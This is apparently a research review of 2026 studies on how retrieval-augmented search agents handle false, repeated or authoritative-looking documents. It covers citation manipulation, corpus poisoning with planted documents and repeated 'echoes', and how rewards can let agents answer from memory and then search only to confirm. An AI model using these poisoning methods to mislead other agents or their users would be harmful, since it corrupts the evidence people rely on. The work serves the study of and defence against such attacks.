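Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested how easily they could change which passage a model cites. They gave a 7-billion-parameter model a question and five passages, and had it cite one passage for each sentence of its answer. They then copied four words from a sentence into a passage that the model hadn't cited for it, and asked the question again. In one case, the model correctly said that Heath Ledger played the Joker and cited an article about him. After they added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the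 cartoon's summary.

Across three sets of Wikipedia-based questions, 13% of citations moved to the altered passage, compared with 2.9% in a set based on other web pages. Both rates are much lower than the 57% in Wallat and colleagues' experiment, but the two tests used different models. The 57% also fell to 12% when the added words went into unrelated documents.

Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents trained from the same model. The training rewarded correct answers but not citing the right source. None of the agents showed a detectable improvement in citing faithfully, and one did slightly worse on one set. The agents received fixed passages in this test, so they might cite differently after their own searches.

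The test shows that a citation can change while the answer and the evidence for it stay the same. This doesn't prove that the answer came from memory, because the model may have learned about Ledger from the original article and then matched words when choosing a citation. Khan and Bhuyan also acknowledge that the altered passage contains the sentence's words, so citing it could count as following the instruction to use the passages.

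A record of what the model believed before a run lets us check whether its answer changed, which citations alone can't show. If Claude Code starts with a confident wrong answer to a BrowseComp question and ends with the right one, something in the run must have changed its answer, and a cited page that supports the new answer is a plausible cause.

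## Filling the corpus with false or repeated documents

Genuine evidence led Claude Code to correct about half of its confident false beliefs on BrowseComp. False evidence can also change an agent's conclusions, and in one test a single false document changed them in most reports. But unless the model already held a belief on the question, such a result doesn't show that the corpus can replace one.

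### One false document in a research report

*Is Deep Research Reliable?* used 100 tasks from DeepResearch Bench, a benchmark of questions that call for a long written report. For each task, the researchers chose one false conclusion, checked by hand that it was false, and prepared documents supporting it. The documents varied in form (research paper, news article, blog or social-media post) and in how authoritative their publisher appeared. The researchers added these documents only to the test systems' search results and published nothing on the web.

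The tests covered two open-source research systems, DeerFlow and WebThinker, each with three models, and Google's Gemini Deep Research. A report counted as adopting the false conclusion only if it endorsed the conclusion, not if it merely mentioned or refuted it.

None of the open-source systems' reports reached the false conclusions when the false documents were absent. With one false document available, an average of 54.7% did. With two to five, the average rose only to 58–61%. Moving the false documents from the top of the search results to the bottom lowered the average by less than two percentage points.

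Authority mattered more. The table gives the share of reports that adopted the false conclusion with up to three documents available.

| Apparent authority of the publisher | Open-source systems, average | Gemini Deep Research |
|---|---|---|
| High | 61.0% | 54% |
| Medium | 57.7% | 46% |
| Low | 46.2% | 8% |

Gemini resisted low-authority sources far better than the other systems. When given a single high-authority document, it adopted the false conclusion in only 27% of reports. But the researchers couldn't alter Gemini's web results, so they gave it the documents as local files. A system may treat local files differently from web pages, so the two columns aren't directly comparable.

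None of the open-source combinations resisted well. The next table shows how often each one retrieved a false document and, when it did, how often it adopted the document's conclusion. The last column is the product of these two rates.

| System and model | Retrieved a false document | Adopted the conclusion after retrieving one | Adopted it overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeerFlow, Intern-S1-Pro | 94% | 80.9% | 76% |
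| DeerFlow, DeepSeek-V4 Pro | 96% | 67.7% | 65% |
| DeerFlow, Qwen3.5-397B | 97% | 61.9% | 60% |
| WebThinker, DeepSeek-V4 Pro | 92% | 65.2% | 60% |
| WebThinker, Intern-S1-Pro | 72% | 76.4% | 55% |
| WebThinker, Qwen3.5-397B | 98% | 51.0% | 50% |

With Intern-S1-Pro, WebThinker adopted the false conclusion much less often than DeerFlow, mostly because it found the false documents less often. When it did find them, it was only slightly less likely than DeerFlow to adopt the conclusion.

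Timing had the largest effect. When the false documents appeared in the first set of search results, 40.5% of reports adopted their conclusion. When they appeared after the last search, just before the system wrote its report, 85.5% did. Later research evidently gave the systems a chance to drop an early false claim. This result seems to contradict the anchor effect that Zhan and colleagues described, in which systems neglected what they found late. The difference may arise because the late documents here offered a ready-made conclusion instead of repeating what the system already had.

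All three models recognised every false document when asked. This is a result of selection, because the three were among the five models that checked each document using a search tool, and the researchers kept only documents that all five judged misleading. Still, the same models relied on those documents when writing a report.

Telling DeerFlow to verify important claims reduced adoption from 60–76% to 37–57%, depending on the model. Having a second agent check the finished report reduced it to 20–58%. Using both produced the lowest adoption for two models, down to 15% for one of them, but for Intern-S1-Pro adoption was slightly higher with both than with either one alone. The second agent searched the same contaminated results, so it may have found the false documents again and taken them as confirmation.

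The study did not measure the systems' prior beliefs. Without false documents, the systems reached these conclusions 0% of the time, but this doesn't show that they believed anything to the contrary. Some of the conclusions concern a method, event or result that doesn't exist, and a model is unlikely to hold a belief about something nobody has described.

### Repetition against a better source

Extra documents made little difference in that study, perhaps because often no other document directly contradicted the first one. Repetition matters more when two sources disagree.

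Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open-weight models two tables that disagreed about one detail of a fictional person, building or other entity, such as a date of birth. The models had to choose one of the two values. The researchers then attributed each table to an invented source and measured how far this changed the model's choice:

source preference = P(A | tables with sources) − P(A | tables alone)

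Here P(A) is the probability the model gives to the answer in the first table. A positive value means the model favours the first table's source over the second's. The researchers showed every pair in both orders because models also tend to favour an answer based on its position.

The models generally preferred government agencies to newspapers, and newspapers to private individuals and social-media users. Eleven of the 13 preferred both agencies and newspapers to either kind of individual. They also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and social-media accounts with more followers.

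Schuster and colleagues then set a government table against social-media information, which they presented in three ways. The middle column gives the average change in source preference compared with a single social-media table.

| Social-media information | Change in points | Source the models then favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Two identical tables from two users | 33.9 | Social media |
| One table that names both users | 6.2 | Government |
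| The same table twice, from one user | 30.0 | Social media |

Adding a second user had little effect unless the table appeared twice, and repeating one user's table was enough to reverse the preference. The models seem to have responded much more to the repeated text than to the number of people behind it.

An instruction to judge credibility and ignore simple repetition weakened the effect but usually didn't restore the original ranking. Training worked better on Gemma-3-4B, the one small model the researchers tried it on. They trained a copy of the model to give the same probabilities when a table was repeated as the original gave when the table appeared once. Combined with an instruction to consider credibility, this training reduced the effect of repetition by 78% to 79%.

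The models had no prior beliefs about these entities, which were fictional, and couldn't search or reason before choosing. The results therefore show how models weigh sources when they have little else to go on. A model that had already learned the date of birth might rely less on either source.

### Repeated claims that hide the evidence

In those tests, the model always saw the better source, but an agent that has to search may not find it. Yang, Zeng and Li (2026) tested this in *EchoSpec* with 1,114 questions from HotpotQA and MuSiQue, which require an agent to combine facts from several Wikipedia articles. Their agents searched 21 million Wikipedia passages, received three per search and could search up to four times.

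For each question, the researchers added one, three or eight "echoes", short passages that stated the same false answer in different words. The original passage with the right answer stayed in the corpus. The main tests used Qwen2.5 models of three sizes, along with Search-R1-7B, an agent trained from the 7-billion-parameter model.

One echo changed between 29% and 48% of an agent's correct answers to the false one, depending on the agent, and eight echoes changed between 58% and 66%. With eight, the largest Qwen model (32 billion parameters) did no better than the smallest, with 63% of its correct answers changed compared with 61%. Search-R1 was the most easily misled, even though its training had made it more accurate on the unaltered corpus. These percentages cover only the 17% to 26% of questions that each agent answered correctly to begin with, about 200 questions for the smallest Qwen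 model.

Adding eight echoes to the corpus also reduced Search-R1's searches per question from 2.49 to about 1.9, whether the echoes gave a false answer or the true one. Search-R1 apparently stopped searching once it retrieved a passage containing an answer.

The next table follows the questions that the smallest Qwen model had answered correctly before the echoes appeared.

| Echoes | Retrieved the true passage | False answer, if it retrieved it | False answer, if it didn't |
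|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.6% | 39.2% | 52.2% |
| 3 | 26.3% | 31.4% | 67.1% |
| 8 | 20.1% | 30.8% | 69.7% |

With eight echoes, the overall rate of false answers is about 62% (0.201 × 30.8% + 0.799 × 69.7%). If the agent always retrieved the true passage and the 30.8% rate still held, the overall rate would halve. The actual drop may be smaller, since the agent probably retrieved the passage on easier questions.

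Yang and colleagues conclude that agents fail to find the evidence but weigh it well once they have it. The data fit the first claim better than the second, because agents still give the false answer three times in ten when they have the true passage.

The study has no closed-book test either, so, as in Longpre and colleagues' experiments, an overturned answer is not always an overturned belief.

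### Training an agent to search past the echoes

The researchers trained agents to resist echoes, using a method they also call EchoSpec. They altered the corpus in five ways, each with a known correct response.

| Change to the corpus | Correct response |
|---|---|
| Add copies of the true evidence | Same answer |
| Add echoes of a false claim | Same answer |
| Add echoes of the true claim | Same answer |
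| Rewrite the evidence to state a new answer | New answer |
| Delete the evidence | Decline to answer |

True and false echoes had the same wording except for the answer, so an agent couldn't tell them apart by style or number. The training had two stages.

1. **Learning from examples.** A 32-billion-parameter model searched with a hint that listed the articles leading to the evidence. The researchers kept runs that reached the evidence or correctly declined, and rejected any that mentioned the hint or used an article title before it had appeared in the question or the results. They then removed the hint and trained a smaller agent on the remaining 3,582 runs.
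2. **Learning from rewards.** The agent practised on the altered corpora. It received 1 point for a right answer with the evidence retrieved or for correctly declining, 0.25 for a right answer without the evidence, 0 for declining when the evidence existed, and −0.1 for a wrong answer. It also received a bonus for retrieving the evidence and the articles leading to it, whatever it answered.

The penalty for wrong answers determines when a guess is worthwhile. Let λ be the size of the penalty and p the chance that the answer is right. If the agent has retrieved the evidence, answering earns p − λ(1 − p) on average and declining earns 0. The agent should therefore answer when

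p > λ / (1 + λ)

With λ = 0.1, the threshold is about 9%. Without the evidence, a right answer earns only 0.25, so the threshold rises to 0.1 / 0.35, or about 29%. Ordinary training gives no penalty, so λ is zero and any guess is worthwhile. When the researchers trained the smallest Qwen model that way, it declined to answer between 3% and 14% of the questions whose evidence had been deleted, down from 47%.

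The researchers left out a step of GRPO, a common training method, that would have cancelled the effect of this choice. GRPO compares several attempts at the same question and divides the differences in reward by their spread. If half the attempts decline and half are wrong, their scores become +1 and −1 whether the penalty is 0.1 or 10. In a test with this division, the agent learned to decline on 61% to 79% of questions that it could have answered.

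The table gives results for the smallest Qwen model. The first three columns are for eight false echoes. The second and third columns cover all questions, including those the agent got wrong before.

| Version | Correct answers overturned | True passage retrieved | Accuracy | Declined when evidence was deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added training | 58.8% | 7.1% | 5.5% | 49.2% |
| Ordinary reward training | 67.7% | 15.9% | 8.1% | 1.4% |
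| EchoSpec | 28.9% | 25.8% | 16.7% | 37.6% |
| No added training, with a filter | 22.8% | 11.4% | 9.4% | 48.0% |
| EchoSpec, with a filter | 12.8% | 29.4% | 19.0% | 36.5% |

The filter, called TrustRAG, removes suspicious groups of similar passages after a search. Alone, it prevented more false answers than EchoSpec did but left the agent less able to find correct answers. Using both together worked best, although the agent still answered fewer than one in five questions correctly.

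The trained agent may have learned partly from the style of the echoes. Eight echoes overturned 19.0% of its correct answers when the same model wrote the training and test echoes, and 38.8% when a different model wrote the test echoes. The agent also declined to answer 27.8% of the questions whose evidence was intact, so its refusals were only loosely related to missing evidence. On seven ordinary question sets, it gave fewer correct answers than Search-R1 (34.9% against 38.4%), but it was right more often when it did answer.

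Both stages of training mattered. Echoes overturned 69.4% of correct answers without the examples and 47.2% without the rewards. Removing the retrieval bonus, or giving full reward for correct answers that lacked evidence, made little difference in single training runs.

The rewritten-evidence test is the closest of these tests to an ordinary corpus swap. Before the rewrite, the trained agent gave the original answer to 25.9% and 28.6% of questions in the two test sets. After the rewrite, it gave the new answer to 13.5% and 16.9%. Search-R1 did about as well before the rewrite but gave the new answer more often afterward, at 15.0% and 19.3%. An agent that is better at resisting false copies may therefore be slightly worse at following a real edit. The researchers suggest that the trained agent sometimes declines when an edited passage conflicts with its parametric knowledge. Without a closed-book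 test, this remains a guess, and other passages that still supported the old answer could have had the same effect.

### When every search result is false

Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet (2026), in *DeepStress*, ran a closed-book test. They also replaced the search tool with a language model that wrote one document of about 100 words in response to each query. This let them control how many documents were false, off-topic or from a disreputable-looking source, changing one property at a time. Twelve systems answered 200 questions from HotpotQA and 200 from BrowseComp-Plus, with up to 100 searches per question.

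The table shows what five of them did when every document was false. "Effort" is a setting for how much the model reasons.

| System | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Ran out of searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 29.0% | 26.0% | 45.0% | 0% |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 24.2% | 8.2% | 4.0% | 63.5% |
| GPT-5 nano, low effort | 23.0% | 45.2% | 31.8% | 0% |
| SpiqaDR, 3 billion parameters | 4.8% | 79.8% | 15.2% | 0% |
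| Search-R1, 7 billion parameters | 10.5% | 89.5% | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5 mini often declined to answer at low effort and kept searching at high effort, while Search-R1 never declined. But GPT-5 mini at high effort ran out of searches on 32% of questions even when every document was good, so running out isn't always a sign of caution.

Disreputable-looking sources had almost no effect on Search-R1 when their content was true, but GPT-5 mini at high effort fell from 63.2% correct to 33.0%, mainly because it kept searching until it reached the limit. This kind of caution could protect a system from false content, but here it lowered accuracy.

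Agents could also notice a problem and answer anyway. When every document was off-topic, SpiqaDR noted this in about 80% of the sampled reasoning steps on BrowseComp-Plus and nearly all on HotpotQA. It still gave a wrong answer to 52.2% of the questions.

### Prior knowledge as protection

When every document was false, the systems answered an average of 33.8% of HotpotQA questions correctly but only 0.3% of BrowseComp-Plus questions. In closed-book tests, without documents, the models scored 18.5% to 68.5% on HotpotQA and no more than 2% on BrowseComp-Plus. Rousseau and colleagues conclude that many of the correct HotpotQA answers came from the models' parametric knowledge.

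The next table compares the two conditions on HotpotQA. Most figures in the last column are estimates, made by doubling a system's combined score because BrowseComp-Plus added almost nothing to it.

| System | Closed-book | All documents false |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 65.5% | 60% |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 61.0% | about 58% |
| GPT-5 nano, low effort | 53.5% | about 46% |
| Search-R1 | 32.0% | about 21% |
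| AutoRefine, 3 billion parameters | 25.0% | about 13% |

The GPT-5 models in the table kept at least 85% of their closed-book score, compared with about two-thirds for Search-R1 and half for AutoRefine. Prior knowledge seems to have protected the GPT-5 models better because they had more of it and kept a larger share of it.

Systems also answered 35.0% of HotpotQA questions correctly when every document was off-topic, and only slightly fewer when every document was false. But wrong answers rose from 29.2% with off-topic documents to 43.7% with false ones, as systems declined less often and more of their runs ended in an answer. The false documents probably misled systems mostly on questions where the model had no answer of its own.

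These are totals, and the study doesn't report whether a system kept the same answers it had given closed-book. Some correct answers may also be lucky guesses. Search-R1's closed-book score was 72.7% on questions that compare two things, where guessing is easier, and 20.5% on the rest.

The false documents were also easier to reject than many real ones would be. One described Claude Debussy as a 17th-century Baroque composer. The errors in different documents didn't have to agree, so no single false answer built up support. Luo and colleagues' models, which read more plausible documents, usually abandoned correct answers they had shown they could give. *DeepStress* can't show whether a model rejected a document because it contradicted the model's memory or because it was absurd. That distinction matters for documents like a hospital's new treatment guideline, which would contradict the model's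 memory without being absurd.

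## Making an agent depend on what it retrieves

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) describes how Search-R1 was rewarded in training only when its final answer exactly matched the accepted one. Such a reward does not depend on where the answer came from. Researchers have since looked for rewards and search procedures that give the retrieved documents more influence.

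### What a reward for correct answers leaves out

Suppose an agent in training has to name the president of Peru in 2017. In one attempt it answers "Kuczynski" from memory. In another it settles on Kuczynski before searching for his name, then gives that answer. In a third it searches for "President of Peru 2017" and answers from the result. *Search-G1* (Cheng, Ma et al., 2026) points out that all three attempts earn full reward, so training strengthens them equally. But different documents would have changed the answer only in the third attempt.

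Some rewards even favour a search that doesn't change the answer. *SIGHT* (2026) has a separate reward for extracting useful evidence, but it also adds 0.1 whenever the agent has searched and its answer is at least partly right. In the example, the confirming search would earn 1.1, while the honest answer from memory would earn 1.0.

When a correct answer earns the same reward whether the agent guessed it or found it in documents, training strengthens whichever habit earns more on the training questions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent's first guess is right on 70% of them and its searches find the answer to 50%. Guessing and then searching for confirmation earns 0.7 per question, while following the documents earns 0.5, so the agent may keep guessing even on questions where its memory is out of date. But Cheng and colleagues' 3-billion-parameter model could answer only 14%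 of a set of Natural Questions from memory, and a model like that should earn much more reward by following the documents. The problem probably grows as models learn more facts.

One partial remedy is to reward each search for the useful evidence it finds. In *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026), agents trained this way found more of the evidence, but when they and other agents had both found it, their answers were about equally good. The reward seems to have changed what the agents retrieved more than how they used it.

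### Scoring the effect of retrieved text

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Information Policy Optimization for Search Agents*, directly reward the agent for using the evidence it retrieves. Their method, CIPO, scores each set of search results by its effect on what the agent writes next.

1. Let the agent complete an attempt, and record its reasoning, queries and search results.
2. Take the reasoning and query that the agent wrote immediately after one set of results. Calculate how likely the model was to write exactly those words with the results visible.
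3. Repeat the calculation with the results masked. The results stay in the record, but the model can't draw on them when it predicts those words. It can still see everything before them, including the results of earlier searches.
4. Subtract the second log-likelihood from the first and divide by the number of tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

The score is

s = [log p(a | h, E) − log p(a | h, masked E)] / m

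where a is the agent's next reasoning and query, h the record up to the search, E the results and m the number of tokens in a.

For example, 20 tokens might have a log-likelihood of −30 with the results visible and −50 with them masked. The score is (−30 + 50) / 20 = 1.0, so seeing the results made each token about 2.7 times as likely on average. If the log-likelihood with the results visible were −48, the score would be only 0.1, because the agent would have been almost as likely to write the same tokens without the results. In the Peru example, a query about Vizcarra's swearing-in, written after reading that Kuczynski had resigned, would probably score well, but one about Kuczynski's economic policy probably wouldn't.

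### Combining the score with the answer reward

The agent makes 16 attempts at each question. Guo and colleagues standardise the evidence scores across those attempts by subtracting their average and dividing by their standard deviation, a measure of spread. They do the same separately for the answer rewards. The credit for turn t is then the sum of its own standardised reward and all later ones,

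A_t = r_t + r_(t+1) + … + r_T

where r_T is the answer reward and the earlier terms are evidence scores. A positive total makes the words of that turn more likely in future, and a negative total makes them less likely.

An invented example shows how the two rewards can conflict. Two attempts each take the maximum of five turns. In the first, the agent answers correctly (+1) but largely ignores its search results (−0.6 each turn). In the second, it follows the results closely (+0.6 each turn) but answers incorrectly (−1).

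| Turn | Right answer, results ignored | Wrong answer, results followed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.4 | +1.4 |
| 2 | −0.8 | +0.8 |
| 3 | −0.2 | +0.2 |
| 4 | +0.4 | −0.4 |
| 5 | +1.0 | −1.0 |

In the last two turns, the answer reward determines whether training encourages or discourages the agent's actions. But in earlier turns, training discourages what the agent did in the successful attempt and encourages what it did in the failed one. Cheng and colleagues avoid this with a reward that ranks every correct attempt above every wrong one.

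The published formulas also assign each score to the turn that ran the search, although the score measures the words of the next turn. If the code does the same, CIPO mainly rewards queries whose results influence the agent, and only indirectly rewards the use of those results.

### Gains from the evidence score

Guo and colleagues tested CIPO on seven question sets. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, it averaged an F1 score of 50.4, compared with 45.7 for the best competing method. With the 3-billion-parameter version, it averaged 45.6, compared with 40.9. Each training step took 5% to 9% longer, but the finished agent takes no more compute to run.

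They also trained the model with each reward alone. The table gives the results for the larger model. The last two columns show how often its reasoning depended on evidence that supported the right answer and on evidence that didn't help.

| Reward | Average F1 | Used supporting evidence | Used irrelevant evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 37.2 | 21.9% | 11.3% |
| Evidence score only | 43.0 | 48.5% | 28.9% |
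| Both | 50.4 | 60.7% | 9.1% |

The first row probably makes the evidence score look more valuable than it is. Its F1 scores match those listed for a version of Search-R1 on all seven question sets. Elsewhere in the paper, ordinary training with GRPO reaches 42.9. Compared with that result, the evidence score adds 7.5 points instead of 13.2, and training on the evidence score alone gives no real improvement.

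To measure guess-and-confirm behaviour, Guo and colleagues had GPT-5.5 read each run and label it "prior-driven" or "evidence-driven". They compared CIPO with IGPO, which rewards each turn for making the correct answer more likely. CIPO reduced the share of prior-driven runs from 70.1% to 58.1%. Among runs with correct answers the share fell from 40.6% to 29.8%, so the drop wasn't just due to CIPO answering more questions correctly. The prior-driven share also rose during IGPO training and fell during CIPO training. This supports the concern that rewarding correctness teaches agents to rely on memory, though IGPO doesn't reward final answers alone.

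The labels are rather uncertain. Under its instructions, GPT-5.5 labels a run evidence-driven if the agent uses results to "verify" its answer, but prior-driven if the results "only confirm" it. An agent that guesses and then checks could fit either description. Guo and colleagues checked the evidence passages by hand but do not report comparing GPT-5.5's labels with human ones.

### True and false text can earn the same score

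CIPO's evidence score measures whether text changed what the agent did, so false text can raise the score just as true text can. If a page names an invented successor to Kuczynski and the agent's next query is about that person, the agent earns a high score. Only the answer reward can count against the agent, and only if the final answer is wrong.

The answer reward, then, can teach caution only if the agent meets false pages in training and loses reward for believing them. Guo and colleagues trained their agents with a local search service like Search-R1's, which searches a fixed copy of Wikipedia. An agent that follows the text there will usually reach the right answer. They report no test with false documents, so we don't know whether CIPO makes agents easier to mislead.

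One of their tests suggests that the answer reward is too weak to cancel an incentive to follow unhelpful text. They kept the reward but calculated the evidence score from only the passages that did not support the right answer. The smaller model then used irrelevant evidence in 45.3% of runs, compared with 10.6% under normal CIPO, and its F1 score fell from 45.6 to 34.5. When they used only the supporting passages instead, its F1 score was 44.8, nearly as high as with normal CIPO, but that version needs someone to label the passages.

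An agent could also earn a high score without changing its plans, by quoting a page in its reasoning and then writing the query it had already intended to write. The quote would raise the score because words copied from a search result are much more likely when the result is visible. Checking the queries separately from the reasoning would show whether this happens.

Cheng and colleagues add another consideration, which is whether the agent needed to search. In their method, a correct answer after a search earns

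1 + λ · d · (1 − b) − η · c

where d estimates whether deleting the documents would change the answer, b estimates whether the model could answer without searching, and c is 1 if the agent searched more than once. The constants λ and η set the size of the bonus and the penalty. A correct answer without any search earns 1 + α · b.

This example uses invented values, λ = 0.5 and α = 0.2, and an agent whose answer depends fully on the results of one search (d = 1). If the agent probably knew the answer already (b = 0.9), it earns 1.05 by searching and 1.18 by answering from memory. If it probably didn't (b = 0.1), it earns 1.45 by searching and 1.02 by answering from memory.

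Like AdaSearch, though, this can teach an agent to skip the searches that would reveal a change in the corpus. Cheng and colleagues tested altered facts and report that their agent's answers depended more on the evidence than those of the other agents in their main comparisons. But they altered facts only for questions on which the agent had searched and answered correctly, so this part of the test couldn't show whether the agent would miss an update by not searching.

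### Training against a prior of known strength

A reward can strengthen only what an agent does, so an agent that never writes a query that could contradict its belief is never rewarded for writing one. This problem is hard to study in an ordinary language model because nobody knows exactly how strong the model's beliefs are.

Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* ("RL" is reinforcement learning, or training by reward), avoided this problem by training small models from scratch on 9 million puzzle games. In a typical game, the model has to open a locked chest using a key or a hammer. The key normally works 80% of the time, but in some games the lock has changed, so the key never works and the hammer does. A failed key looks the same whether or not the lock has changed.

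The researchers controlled the model's prior in three ways. They varied how many games showed each rule (from 900 to 90,000), how often the rule changed, and how often the recorded player switched tools in time. Because they knew these numbers, they could calculate what an ideal player should believe. If the lock has changed in a share v of games, then after k failures of the key the probability that it has changed in this one is

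v / [v + (1 − v) · 0.2^k]

With v = 5%, the probability that the lock has changed is 21% after one failure and 57% after two. The key works only 80% of the time even on an unchanged lock, so if the player has one try left, the hammer is the better choice once that probability passes 44%.

The next table shows how likely the models were to choose the hammer before and after training with a reward for winning.

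| Situation | Chance the lock has changed | Before | After | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lock changes in 5% of games, one failure | 21% | 22% | 10% | Key |
| Lock changes in 5% of games, two failures | 57% | 56% | 77% | Hammer |
| Lock changes in 30% of games, one failure | 68% | 67% | 84% | Hammer |

Before the reward training, the models' choices matched the ideal probabilities almost exactly. Afterwards, they favoured the better choice more strongly, even when it went against the usual rule. Rewarding success therefore didn't make them more likely in general to stick to the usual rule.

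Training taught the model to switch only when the original games showed timely switches often enough. When the recorded players switched to the hammer in 1 of 23 decisions after two failures, most training runs taught the model to switch. When they switched in 1 of 232 or fewer, none of 90 runs did, and training cut the model's already small chance of trying the hammer by a quarter to a half. Across all 210 runs, 138 taught the model to switch on none of nine rules, 53 on all nine, and 19 on some.

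Learning to switch depended on how often training compared attempts in which the hammer succeeded. GRPO compares attempts at the same problem, so the model learns nothing from a group in which every attempt has the same result. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues estimated in advance how many groups would contain a win with the hammer. A run with about 35 such groups had an even chance of learning to switch, and a run with about 80 had a 90% chance.

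This explains why large groups did badly. A run with 102,400 attempts in groups of 256 covers 400 problems, and the lock has changed in about 20 of those, so at most about 20 groups can contain a win for the hammer. Only 1 of 10 such runs succeeded. When the researchers repeated the same 400 problems eight times, all 10 runs succeeded. More training also fixed some of the failures at 1 in 232. With four or eight times the budget, 15 of 20 runs learned to switch.

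The comparison with search agents is loose because these models had at most 85 million parameters and their evidence came from their own failed actions rather than from documents. The figure of 35 is specific to this game and training method. The researchers also tested OLMo-3-7B, an ordinary language model, on single decisions. After one failure, it switched tools 95% of the time on rules where its prior was weak and 74% of the time on rules where its prior was strong. It couldn't play whole games reliably enough for the researchers to train it further.

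Still, the result fits Yang and colleagues' reason for starting EchoSpec's training with examples. Their untrained agents rarely searched past the first false echoes, so a reward would have had little of this behavior to reinforce. Anyone training an agent to look for evidence against its beliefs may also need to start with examples, or at least check how often the agent already does this.

### Changes that need no retraining

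Other researchers changed the search procedure without changing the model. In *FVA-RAG* (Ravishankara, 2025), a system drafts an answer and then searches for evidence that refutes it. In *Explore Before Committing*, an agent follows several hypotheses in separate searches before choosing an answer. In *From Inertia to Objectivity* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an agent judges its search results without seeing its own earlier steps.

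| Procedure | Main result | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Search for refutations | About 80% on TruthfulQA, compared with 71% to 74% for two other methods (GPT-4o) | An extra model to detect contradictions, and an unmeasured delay |
| Explore several hypotheses | 46.7% to 60.0% on a small BrowseComp subset (Qwen3.5-122B) | About three times the tool calls of a single search (139 compared with 42, measured with Kimi-K2.5) |
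| Isolate the agent from its history | 54.9% to 61.8% on GAIA (GPT-4o) | 46% more text written by the model, though 33% fewer tokens in total; it sometimes discards a page it needs |

**Searching for refutations.** One system is asked whether doctors recommend defibrillation when a patient's heart has flatlined. Its draft answer, based on a first search, is yes, as television dramas often suggest. The system then writes queries meant to contradict the draft and finds guidelines that recommend chest compressions instead. A separate model estimates how likely each new passage is to contradict the draft. If the estimate for any passage reaches 50%, the system rewrites its answer using both sets of results.

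TruthfulQA suits this method well because its 817 questions target common misconceptions. Even so, on one of the two test corpora, the method missed 60 questions that a competing method got right, though it got 124 right that the other missed. Ravishankara didn't run the system without the refuting queries, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from them.

One contradicting passage is enough to trigger a rewrite, so a false document could have a large effect. If the draft is correct and the corpus contains a false claim against it, a search for refutations is quite likely to find that claim. Similarly, telling MiniMax to look for opposing evidence made it less accurate in Xiao and Yu's planted-guess experiment.

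**Exploring several hypotheses.** If the agent decides that a question has more than one promising direction, it proposes up to five hypotheses and starts a separate search for each. Each search runs without access to the others, so favouring one hypothesis early can't keep the agent from investigating the rest. The agent then compares the evidence from all the searches and either answers or starts another round.

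Much of the improvement comes from searching several times. Five ordinary searches followed by a vote raised Qwen3.5-122B's score to 56.7%, so the hypotheses added only 3.3 points. All the scores on this subset are multiples of one-sixtieth, which suggests that it has 60 questions and that the difference is two questions. The method still beat voting with all three models tested and made about a third fewer tool calls. It sometimes did worse than voting when the agent had fewer than four hypotheses to explore.

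In the same study's analysis of ordinary searches, agents did best when they searched for specific candidates and changed direction often. Those that searched this way but seldom changed direction succeeded only 25% of the time. These results also suggest that guessing isn't the main problem. But the same model writes all the hypotheses, so if its memory is outdated, all five guesses could be too.

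**Isolating the agent from its history.** Zhang and colleagues first tested whether models judge their own searches less critically. They showed each model the same search results both as the outcome of a search it had just made and as information from outside. In 245 cases, the results were irrelevant and the model should have searched again. In another 209, it should have opened a page. The table gives the share of correct decisions.

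| Model | Irrelevant results, own search | Irrelevant results, supplied | Useful results, own search | Useful results, supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4% | 25% | 100% | 92% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | 59% | 98% | 86% |
| Qwen3-max | 26% | 41% | 98% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31% | 62% | 98% | 96% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 66% | 87% | 98% | 90% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 68% | 82% | 95% | 92% |

Every model rejected irrelevant results more often when they came from outside. Models also opened useful pages slightly less often, but the gain was larger than the loss in every case.

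Zhang and colleagues conclude that models lose objectivity about their own actions. Xiao and Yu found no such effect when they described an agent's earlier steps as someone else's work. The format may explain the difference. In Zhang and colleagues' test, the supplied results came without any record of a search, whereas a model that sees its own search call may continue with the usual next step, opening a page. Showing the model a search made by another agent would distinguish between these explanations.

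Their full system uses isolation twice. A filter receives only the task, the query and the search results, and decides whether any page is worth opening. When the agent has an answer, a second component checks each step of its reasoning separately. With GPT-4o on GAIA, removing the filter lowered accuracy from 61.8% to 59.4%, and removing the checks lowered it to 57.0%. On a test of 165 questions, these are differences of four and eight answers.

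The filter's mistakes matter to anyone who updates a corpus. In one case, the filter rejected a company's annual report because the search result showed only the title and date, and the needed figure was deep inside the report. The filter also has the same parametric knowledge as the agent. Hiding the agent's earlier queries keeps the filter from seeing any mention of Kuczynski, but if the model learned in training that he is president, it could still judge an article about Vizcarra irrelevant.
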